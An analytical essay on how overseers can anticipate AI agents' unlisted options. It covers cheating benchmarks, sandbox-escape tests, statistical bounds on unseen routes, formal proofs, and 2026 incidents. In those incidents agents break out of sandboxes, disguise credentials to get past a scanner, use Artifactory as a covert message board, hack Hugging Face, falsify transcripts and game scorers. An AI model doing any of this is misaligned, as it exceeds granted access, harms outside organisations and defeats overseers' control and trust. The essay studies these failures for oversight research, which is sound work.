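Explaining what to do about a faulty test sometimes worked much better. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with the loosest instructions and 1 per cent with the strictest. The strictest instructions told it to stop and point out any test that contradicted the description, and not to tailor the code to the tests. This supports Armstrong's hope that an agent can learn the point of a ban. On the realistic software tasks, however, similar instructions only reduced GPT-5's cheating from 66 to 54 per cent.

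Letting agents give up honestly by asking for a human made a larger difference there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. These are all 2025 models, so the percentages are out of date, but the experiment shows how much an overseer can change an agent's behaviour without changing its ability.

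| Test | Did specialists already know the route? | Did it use a permitted action? |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench, planted weaknesses | Yes. All of them were public. | Yes. The agent could do anything necessary. |
| SandboxEscapeBench, unplanned routes | Yes, but the researchers had overlooked them. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Zero Energy | Probably not all of it. AISI reports new techniques. | Yes. The agent's job was to break in. |
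| AISI's July runs | Yes. Fake identities and malicious code are old tricks. | Unclear. AISI allowed internet use without setting limits on it. |
| AISI's September test | Yes. It resembled the July attack. | Not after AISI rewrote the instructions. |
| ImpossibleBench | Yes. Programmers know these tricks. | Editing the tests broke an explicit ban. The other methods broke only the broader instructions. |

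In tests of whether agents are inclined to get around restrictions, they have so far found mostly familiar routes. The best evidence that agents can find something new to specialists comes from Zero Energy and Irregular's tests, where researchers had asked the agents to attack.

### What a clean record can rule out

One success proves that a route exists. Failures are harder to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded on the next attempt.

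Suppose an overseer runs an agent 300 times and never sees it use a route that isn't on the list. If the chance of a new route in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is

(1 − p)^300

When *p* is 1 per cent, this is about 4.9 per cent. If the true rate were higher than 1 per cent, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent an approximate 95 per cent upper bound. For *n* clean runs, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is known as the *rule of three*.

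If a company then runs the agent 10,000 times, a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 100 runs with a new route. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests can't distinguish that from 1 per cent. To lower the bound to one run in 10,000, the overseer would need 30,000 clean runs. Those would cost about $30,000 at a dollar each, as in many of the SandboxEscapeBench attempts, but about $5 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

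AISI's July exercise included too few runs of most models to show that they rarely take unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 78 of the 122 runs, leaving 44 for the other five models, or about nine each. None of those five did anything unsanctioned, but nine clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 28 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound from the full formula, since the rule of three is inaccurate for so few runs).

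The rule also assumes that the overseer notices every new route. Zhong and colleagues used language models to detect cheating, and the models caught 42 to 65 per cent of it on the realistic software tasks. If an overseer's monitor catches only half of the new routes, 300 apparently clean runs give a bound of 2 per cent instead of 1.

### Estimating what is left from what turned up once

Often the record isn't clean, and the overseer has seen a few surprising routes. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be something new is

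number of things seen exactly once / number of observations

If 1,000 runs contain four routes that appeared once each, the estimate is 4/1,000, or 0.4 per cent. This comes from treating a randomly chosen run as if it had come last. Its route would have been new only if no other run had used it, which is true of four of the 1,000 runs.

The 0.4 per cent is the chance that a single run will use any of the unseen routes. It doesn't measure how many of these routes there are or how harmful they would be. In 10,000 further runs, the overseer should expect about 40 that use a route missing from the test record. The estimate is rough because it is based on only four routes, and the true figure could easily be twice as high.

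Ecologists have the same difficulty when they catch a few animals of each species and want to know how many species they have missed. One of their formulas, due to Anne Chao, estimates the smallest plausible number of unseen species as

(species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice)

With four routes seen once and two seen twice, this gives 16/4, or at least four more routes.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied these methods to *fuzzing*, a form of software testing in which a tool feeds a program millions of automatically generated inputs to see whether any trigger faults. Böhme treated each input as a sample and each kind of program behaviour as a species. Even a tester who has found no faults can then estimate how likely the next input is to reveal a new kind of behaviour, and decide whether to continue.

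For agents, the estimate depends on how finely the overseer sorts the routes. If each of the four unplanned routes out of the containers had turned up once in 1,000 runs, counting them separately would put the chance of a new route on the next run at 0.4 per cent. But two of the routes used standard login details and two used a second flaw in an old kernel. Counting them as two classes, each seen twice, would put the chance of a new class at zero. The overseer could reasonably conclude that a new class of route is unlikely and still meet a new route from a known class.

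### Why the next agent may not resemble the last

All these estimates assume that future runs will be like the tests. Someone who surveys a lake with a coarse net may catch the same few large species again and again, and the Good–Turing estimate will fall towards zero. That estimate is right for the coarse net, but it can't predict how many small fish a finer net would catch.

A more capable model can find routes that a weaker one missed. GPT-5 made about 25 attempts at the five hardest container scenarios and failed every time, which puts an upper bound of roughly 11 per cent on its success rate. Mythos Preview, released months later and run with a larger budget, solved each of those scenarios at least once in five attempts, a success rate of at least 20 per cent. The bound was correct for GPT-5 with 2.5 million tokens, but more runs with GPT-5 would not have made it apply to Mythos Preview.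 Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not predict GPT-6 Astra's performance.

An agent that keeps notes or learns from experience can also change between runs. Many fuzzing tools adapt similarly by saving any input that reaches a new part of the program and building later inputs from it. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimates for such tools put the remaining risk much too low, because the chance of hitting a particular fault rises as the tool adapts. An engineer who trusted those estimates might need a test many times longer to reach the level of risk they thought they had already reached. The researchers worked out better estimates, but they could examine exactly how the tools adapted. Nobody has an equally precise description of how an AI agent will use what it learned in earlier runs. In July, AISI's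 agents also learned from messages that one of them had left.

Test results may stop applying when the overseer changes the conditions an agent works under, even if the agent stays the same. GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time under one set of instructions and 92 per cent under another, so a company couldn't rely on the low rate from the strict instructions if its staff wrote looser ones. New tools, larger budgets and harder tasks could have similar effects. An overseer can reduce some of this risk by repeating the tests after every change, and by testing with the largest budget and most permissive settings the agent will ever have.

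That helps less if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September results, since GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. The test also started from a kind of failure AISI had already seen. It could measure how often that failure recurred, but AISI calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

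## Laboratory incidents of 2026

AISI planned its tests around agents that might misbehave. In 2026, agents also got around limits inside AI companies' own research systems, while staff were training a model, measuring its skills or using it. These incidents are good evidence of what overseers assume in ordinary work, but because nobody controlled the conditions, they are poor evidence of how often agents get around limits. Most of the details come from the companies responsible.

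### An hour spent looking for a way to post

By early summer, some OpenAI staff were using a model built to work by itself for very long periods. In one internal test, it entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the model followed the contest's instructions, under which entrants post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and posted its result.

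According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when earlier models met a barrier to posting, they stopped and went back to the user. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured what a more persistent model would do. The earlier models' good record was also weak evidence that the sandbox was secure, because they had stopped before finding the flaw.

OpenAI quickly took the post down. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not reverse it because other contestants had already seen the post. Six later record-setting entries cite the post, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

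On another task, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, an example of a nearest unblocked strategy. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable by itself.

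OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. In one, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

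OpenAI published this account on 20 July and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A service for installing software

OpenAI trains and tests agents in containers, many of which have no direct access to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside. Agents could then install packages without contacting the internet themselves. This arrangement relied on agents using Artifactory only to get software. Many agents shared the same Artifactory login details.

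On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began to leave their own. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents used login details it had given them and didn't exploit any flaw.

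This was a storage channel in Lampson's sense, a type of route that specialists had known about for more than fifty years. OpenAI had thought of Artifactory as a way to deliver software, and agents running separate tasks had no obvious reason to write to one another.

By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and on 26 June others used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Staff investigating the next day discovered the break-in. Over 5 and 6 July they switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, removed the shared login details from new work, blocked the vulnerable parts and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

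On 8 July agents were leaving messages in Artifactory again. In May they had written notes in files, but this time they created folders with the messages in their names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that an agent could do this with the minimal permissions needed to install software. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

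The new method looks like another nearest unblocked strategy, since a folder's name can carry a message almost as well as a file can. But OpenAI had aimed its restrictions at the administrator break-in, not at messages, and the leaders of its incident response didn't yet understand what the agents had been using Artifactory for.

The agent that started the main board in July didn't know about the earlier one. It was searching Artifactory for useful code when it noticed that it could create folders, and it worked out hours later that other agents might read the folder names. But OpenAI points out that the research model behind most of the July agents had been in training while the earlier board existed. Replacing Artifactory with a fresh copy removed the old messages but didn't change what the model had learned.

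### From messages to an attack

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 joined the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

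Within hours, the agents on the board had found a way to work out the correct answers without doing the tasks. They thought they couldn't use it, because they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. They spent the next few days trying to get around this check. OpenAI hadn't included it, so the agents could have submitted the answers at once and received full marks.

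Hundreds of agents shared this work. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the results might help the others, and a few recruited volunteers for such experiments. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that even a very long-lived agent could not have reached alone. An overseer who lists what one isolated agent can do will miss these options, because they exist only for a group. A rule against communication would have covered all of them, but only if OpenAI had enforced it everywhere agents could leave a trace.

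On 10 July, an agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours. Less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems, the agents had administrator-level access to parts of them. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

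The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but they went ahead because they expected it to help the group. This counts against relying on Armstrong's proposal alone, since they understood the limit and still didn't keep to it.

Investigators disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Its staff thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the first motive, because a site that might hold the answers is an obvious target for an agent trying to cheat. The second motive depended on the agents' mistake about the scorer, which would have been much harder to predict.

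Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered its agents' role only after an alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on the same day another internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. An inventory of Artifactory from before the incident would not have included that material.

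### Hard tasks and long runs

No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be attacked through the flaw the agent is told to use, so many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. If the estimate is right, some of the tasks that models have "solved" can't be solved through that flaw either, and the models presumably got the answer some other way.

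OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when it let them reason for longer. This is what one would expect if an agent keeps searching after it runs out of legitimate ideas. Suppose an agent stuck on a task has a 1 per cent chance per hour of finding the board. After 5 hours the chance is about 5 per cent, and after 50 hours it is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 per cent.

An overseer who tested agents for 5 hours and then let them run for 50 would badly underestimate how many would find it.

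The scoring gave a stuck agent no reason to stop. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined it and found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an article in Fortune. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a failure earns nothing, and cheating works with probability *q*. Cheating then has an expected score of *q*, which is always better than admitting defeat. If the overseer takes away *c* points for cheating that fails, the expected score becomes

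*q* − (1 − *q*)*c*

which is below zero whenever *c* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*). For a cheat with a 10 per cent chance of success, a penalty of just over a ninth of a point would be enough. The penalty would have to be larger if the overseer caught only some of the failed attempts.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" when explaining the incident. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that letting agents ask for a human greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models.

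Training had also rewarded the agents for finding unintended ways to complete tasks. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that it had administrator rights the designers hadn't meant it to use, and used them to change the time. It received full credit. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the research model.

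An overlooked option in training can therefore do damage beyond the task where it occurs, because a model rewarded for using it learns to look for others. Financiarul describes an Anthropic experiment that supports this. After researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, it became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one of them, it attacked systems outside its task to get the answers.

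OpenAI thinks the message board had a similar origin. It trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they carried the habit over to situations where the tool was switched off.

### Whether OpenAI had failed to foresee it

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

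If OpenAI had been given an accurate description on 7 July of what its agents would do over the following week, the people who had handled the June alert would have learned little from the part about a message board, since they had already seen one. The leaders of the incident response would have learned a great deal. For this test, a large company isn't a single overseer, because an option can be on one team's list and missing from another's. At OpenAI, the people who knew about the board weren't the ones who decided what to restrict.

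Nobody had known about the flaw that let agents reach the internet on 9 July. But agents had already used other people's Hugging Face login details in May, while looking for files they needed. OpenAI had records of this activity, although it seems that nobody recognised it until the investigation after the attack.

OpenAI's technical report lists the risks its controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled network traffic and too little visibility into a model's network activity. It doesn't list agents messaging one another. The report is weaker evidence of what OpenAI had planned for than a threat model from before the event would be, but if it is accurate, the message board was an option OpenAI hadn't listed in May. By July, failure to act on the signs was a larger part of the problem. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

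The staff may have misread those signals because they viewed them as a security matter. An alert caused by an unknown intruder is an emergency, but one caused by the company's own test of hacking skills can look like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first treated even the July attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to unacceptable strategies when tasks were hard.

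In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing created foreseeable threats and that the company ignored warning signs, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC's coverage. No court has yet tested these claims. An overseer can fail to foresee an option that was foreseeable. This arguably happened in May with the message board, which a specialist who knew about storage channels could have pointed out.

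### Missing safeguards and limited access

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Its commercial products filter dangerous cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI says these filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe.

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial models, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. In its technical report, it attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to the set-up of its programming agent, Codex, in another.

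Even if the figure is right, it measures the models' inclination more than their ability, and it comes from a test designed around a failure OpenAI had already seen. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. Those seven might have achieved very little without the others, or one might still have found the login details. But the result suggests that the July agents are a poor guide to how often the company's ordinary products behave this way.

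The outside investigators worked under limits too. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from what they published. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They couldn't run the research model responsible for most of the attack. They also agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour, so the explanations about rewards and collaboration rest on OpenAI's own work.

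The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, many of them millions of tokens long. Nobody could read them all in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators noticed only much later, and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators didn't catch them lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if the agents had lied.

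The attacking agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly to test ways of deceiving the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications and couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable part of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages, looked for the agents that had sent them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Their conclusions about motives are less certain because they depend on how the analysing agents selected and summarised the reasoning.

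### Later cases and other companies

After 20 July, OpenAI took much broader measures than it had two weeks earlier. It removed Artifactory from the research environment, required virtual machines for all the work there, and at first blocked every outside connection. It also shut down the research model. Its longer-term plan includes a second, independent layer of network controls and AI monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

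On 20 September, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that it had bypassed a filter on internet addresses, so OpenAI's new restrictions had again left a gap. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such behaviour but still lacked a reliable way to stop a run. It later paused training of its most capable models.

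ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes six more cases that OpenAI published that month. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. In another, agents shared files through a public website although their task allowed only local files. In a third, a user asked a model for a source for an answer about the sizes of lakes. The model had calculated the answer itself, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The user presumably expected it to look for an existing source.

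Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests and evidently believed they were better isolated from real systems than they were. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

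| Case | Did specialists already know the route? | Did it use a permitted action? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model's public post | They knew that sandboxes have flaws. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone knew about this one. | No. OpenAI had limited it to Slack, although the contest's instructions said otherwise. |
| Message board in May | Yes. It was a storage channel. | Yes, as far as access went. OpenAI had supplied the login details. |
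| Message board in July | Yes, and some OpenAI staff had seen the earlier board. | Partly. The software allowed agents to create folders, but OpenAI meant them to work alone. |
| Reaching the internet on 9 July | They knew the class of route but not the particular flaw. | No. |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Partly. Intruders often use exposed login details, but the agents also had to find flaws in the company's systems. | No. The agents themselves recognised that it was out of scope. |
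| September filter case | They knew that network filters can leave gaps. | No. |
| Anthropic's tests | Yes, for malicious software packages. | Unclear. Anthropic had asked for attacks, but not on real organisations. |

These agents broke many more rules than the evolved programs did, partly because their overseers had written more rules. Most of the routes they used were of types that security specialists already knew. The flaws in Artifactory are the best evidence among these incidents that agents found something new to everyone, although the agents were taking a test of that skill.

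### Counting incidents

By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in a report based partly on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes them as cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. They include sandbox escapes and invented results. An agent can invent a result without finding an option its overseer had missed, so the total is not a count of unforeseen affordances.

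Later totals are larger and even harder to compare. California says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had made 27 of those cases public. Fortune counted over 100 incidents across the industry by October. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, says OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards, most of them in internal tests and with no known harm.

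Each total depends on what whoever compiles it treats as an incident and how hard anyone looked. Painter (2026) argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do. To estimate how often agents find options their overseers never listed, policymakers would also need to know how many runs the companies searched and what the staff in charge of each run had expected the agent to be able to do.

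## Proofs that an unlisted option does not exist

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that an agent has no unlisted route left, which clean test runs and incident counts can't do. Such a proof works like the earlier check of five commands, which covered every sequence of them, including ones nobody had imagined.

A proof that an unlisted option does not exist is about a mathematical model of the system. If the model leaves out something important, the real system can still fail even though the proof is correct.

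### Covering every sequence of commands

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer proposed a general way to state that one group of users has no effect on what another group sees, a property they called *noninterference*.

Take any sequence *w* of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Delete every command that came from group G, and call the shorter sequence *w*′. Group G does not interfere with a user *u* if

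what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after *w*′

for every possible *w*. If G is everyone who handles secrets and *u* is a member of the public, then deleting all the secret inputs must leave the public output unchanged.

Suppose a machine has two users. Sara works on something secret and Paul doesn't. The machine keeps a counter for each of them, and each user sees only their own. The only command is "add", which adds one to the counter of whoever gives it. If the commands come from Paul, Sara, Sara and Paul, in that order, Paul sees 2, just as he would if Sara had given no commands.

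To cover every other sequence, we can compare a run of the full sequence with a run of the shortened one, command by command. Paul's counter starts at zero in both. When Sara gives a command, the full run changes only her counter, and the shortened run skips the command. When Paul gives one, both runs add one to his counter. His counter, which is all he can see, therefore stays equal in the two runs, however long they are. These two checks, one for each user's command, cover infinitely many sequences. Even a superintelligent agent in Sara's place would have no sequence of commands that changed what Paul sees in this model.

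An overseer couldn't get the same result from a list of forbidden outputs. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* says that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours". If Paul sees a 2, the machine has leaked only if he would have seen something else had Sara acted differently, so the overseer has to compare runs.

This also makes the property easy to lose between the design and the finished program. Suppose the design lets a light on Paul's screen be on or off, without specifying which. For convenience, a programmer makes the light switch on whenever Sara is busy. Both states of the light fit the design, but Paul can now tell from the light whether Sara is busy.

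The office manager whose agent published a salary spreadsheet could have tried to prove that the agent's commands would never affect what visitors to the company's website see. The proof would have failed at the command for moving files, because files in one of the folders appeared on the website. The manager would then have discovered an option they hadn't thought of. But if the manager's model of the system had left out the link between that folder and the website, the proof would have succeeded and the agent could still have published the spreadsheet.

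An agent that affected nobody would be useless. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this with policies that let two groups communicate only through a particular channel. A proof can then show that the model has no other channel, but it doesn't limit what the agent might achieve through the permitted one, such as persuading the person who reads its reports.

### The same machine with a clock

Noninterference fails if Sara and Paul's machine also has a clock that shows both users how many commands the machine has carried out. If Paul gives one command, Sara gives two, and Paul gives another, the clock shows 4, but without Sara's commands Paul would see 2.

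Sara can use the clock to send Paul any message. Between each of his commands and the next, she gives one command to send a 1 and none to send a 0. To send 101, she gives one command, then none, then one, and Paul sees the clock rise by 2, then 1, then 2.

The machine without a clock might have leaked in the same way. If each command took a moment to carry out and Paul owned a wristwatch, he could have noticed when Sara was busy. The proof about the counters was still correct, because the model did not include time. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users could presumably get information in ways outside the system, but didn't try to describe them. They divided the work into four stages: finding out what security people need, stating it formally, modelling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only verification is purely mathematical.

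The designer can close this leak by giving Sara and Paul alternating turns of fixed length, and letting each turn run in full even if nobody uses it. The clock then advances at the same rate whatever Sara does, but the machine sits idle during her turn if she has nothing for it to do.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a very small operating-system core that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. By 2009, seL4's developers had proved that its code in the programming language C does what its specification requires. They have since proved that the specification implies strong security properties. On some types of processor they have also verified the translation from C into the instructions the processor runs, so users there no longer have to trust the software that does the translating.

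The proofs also rule out classes of common programming errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allocated for data. Intruders often use such errors to start the weird machines that Dullien described. seL4's developers caution that not every property holds on every platform, and that users may expect things of the kernel that have not yet been proved.

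An overseer could run an AI agent on top of seL4 without analysing the agent, since the proofs are about the kernel and don't depend on ordinary programs behaving well. The proofs hold only under the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) are correct. | A mistake in those lines |
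| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state. | A mistake in those lines |
| The hardware works as the model predicts. | A faulty chip, tampering or a cosmic ray |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly. | A mistake in the low-level code that does this |
| Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly. | A faulty driver for such a device |
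| The model includes every channel through which information can leak. | Timing |

The last assumption matters only for the proof that secrets don't leak, and the developers know it is false. That proof covers the kernel's storage channels but not its timing channels, so it wouldn't rule out a leak like Spectre. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on preventing timing channels between programs. The researchers have evaluated mechanisms for this and are formalising what it would mean for them to be correct, which they must do before they can prove anything about them.

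seL4's developers regard the list of assumptions as an advantage because someone deciding whether to trust seL4 can examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems.

### Where three verified systems failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three coordinate data across several computers, and each came with a computer-checked proof of correctness.

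| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (the rules by which the computers coordinate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

(At one point the paper mentions four bugs in the tools, but it describes only three, and the total of 16 is right only with three.)

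The *shim layer* connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Most of its bugs came from assumptions that were false in practice. Verdi's server, for example, periodically replaced the saved copy of its data, but it erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data. Chapar's verified program needed a reliable network, but its shim sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them.

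Another bug gave Verdi's users an option nobody had meant to offer. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, so a user could put a line break inside a request and make the server run several commands instead of one.

One of the Verdi crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. When one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function ran out of memory while listing the requests that computer had missed. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

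IronFleet's specification didn't require that each request take effect exactly once, although the program did ensure this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the part that discards repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't count it as a bug, because they understood the requirement differently. In a more serious bug, one of the verification tools reported success if the program that searches for proofs crashed, so even a program containing a plainly false claim would pass.

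The proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. In a study that took more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols and found none. A year of bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use included 12 such mistakes. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems have many more features and users. But they explain the absence of protocol bugs by noting that a verified part can break its proved properties only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or tools contain a matching mistake that hides it.

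### The attack on WPA2

In 2017, most Wi-Fi networks used the WPA2 security standard. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it and the router exchange four messages, called a *handshake*, to agree on a secret key. In 2005, researchers analysed the handshake and concluded that the key would stay secret even if an attacker tampered with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption was secure as long as a device never used the same key and packet number together twice. Each device counted its packets to avoid repeating a number with the same key.

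In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make a phone install the same key again, which reset its packet counter to zero. They wrote that nobody had found an attack on the Wi-Fi handshake in over a decade, apart from guessing the password.

Suppose a phone encrypts a message by adding secret digits to it, digit by digit, and dropping any carry, so the message 472 plus the secret digits 586 gives 958. If the phone resets its counter, it uses 586 again, and the message 109 becomes 685. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses that the first message was 472 can subtract it from 958 the same way, without borrowing, to recover 586, then subtract 586 from 685 to read the second message.

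The eavesdropper never learned the key, so the proved properties of the handshake still held. The proofs about the encryption also remained correct, because they assumed that packet numbers never repeat. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at how they worked together. He also blames the standard, which was hard for researchers to get and didn't formally describe the handshake's states. Some software made the attack worse. On Android 6, for example, reinstalling the key replaced it with zeros, so an attacker didn't need the real one.

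Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures to the attack, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. Nobody had proved that any of these countermeasures worked, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of the attack that bypassed both their own countermeasures and the adopted one.

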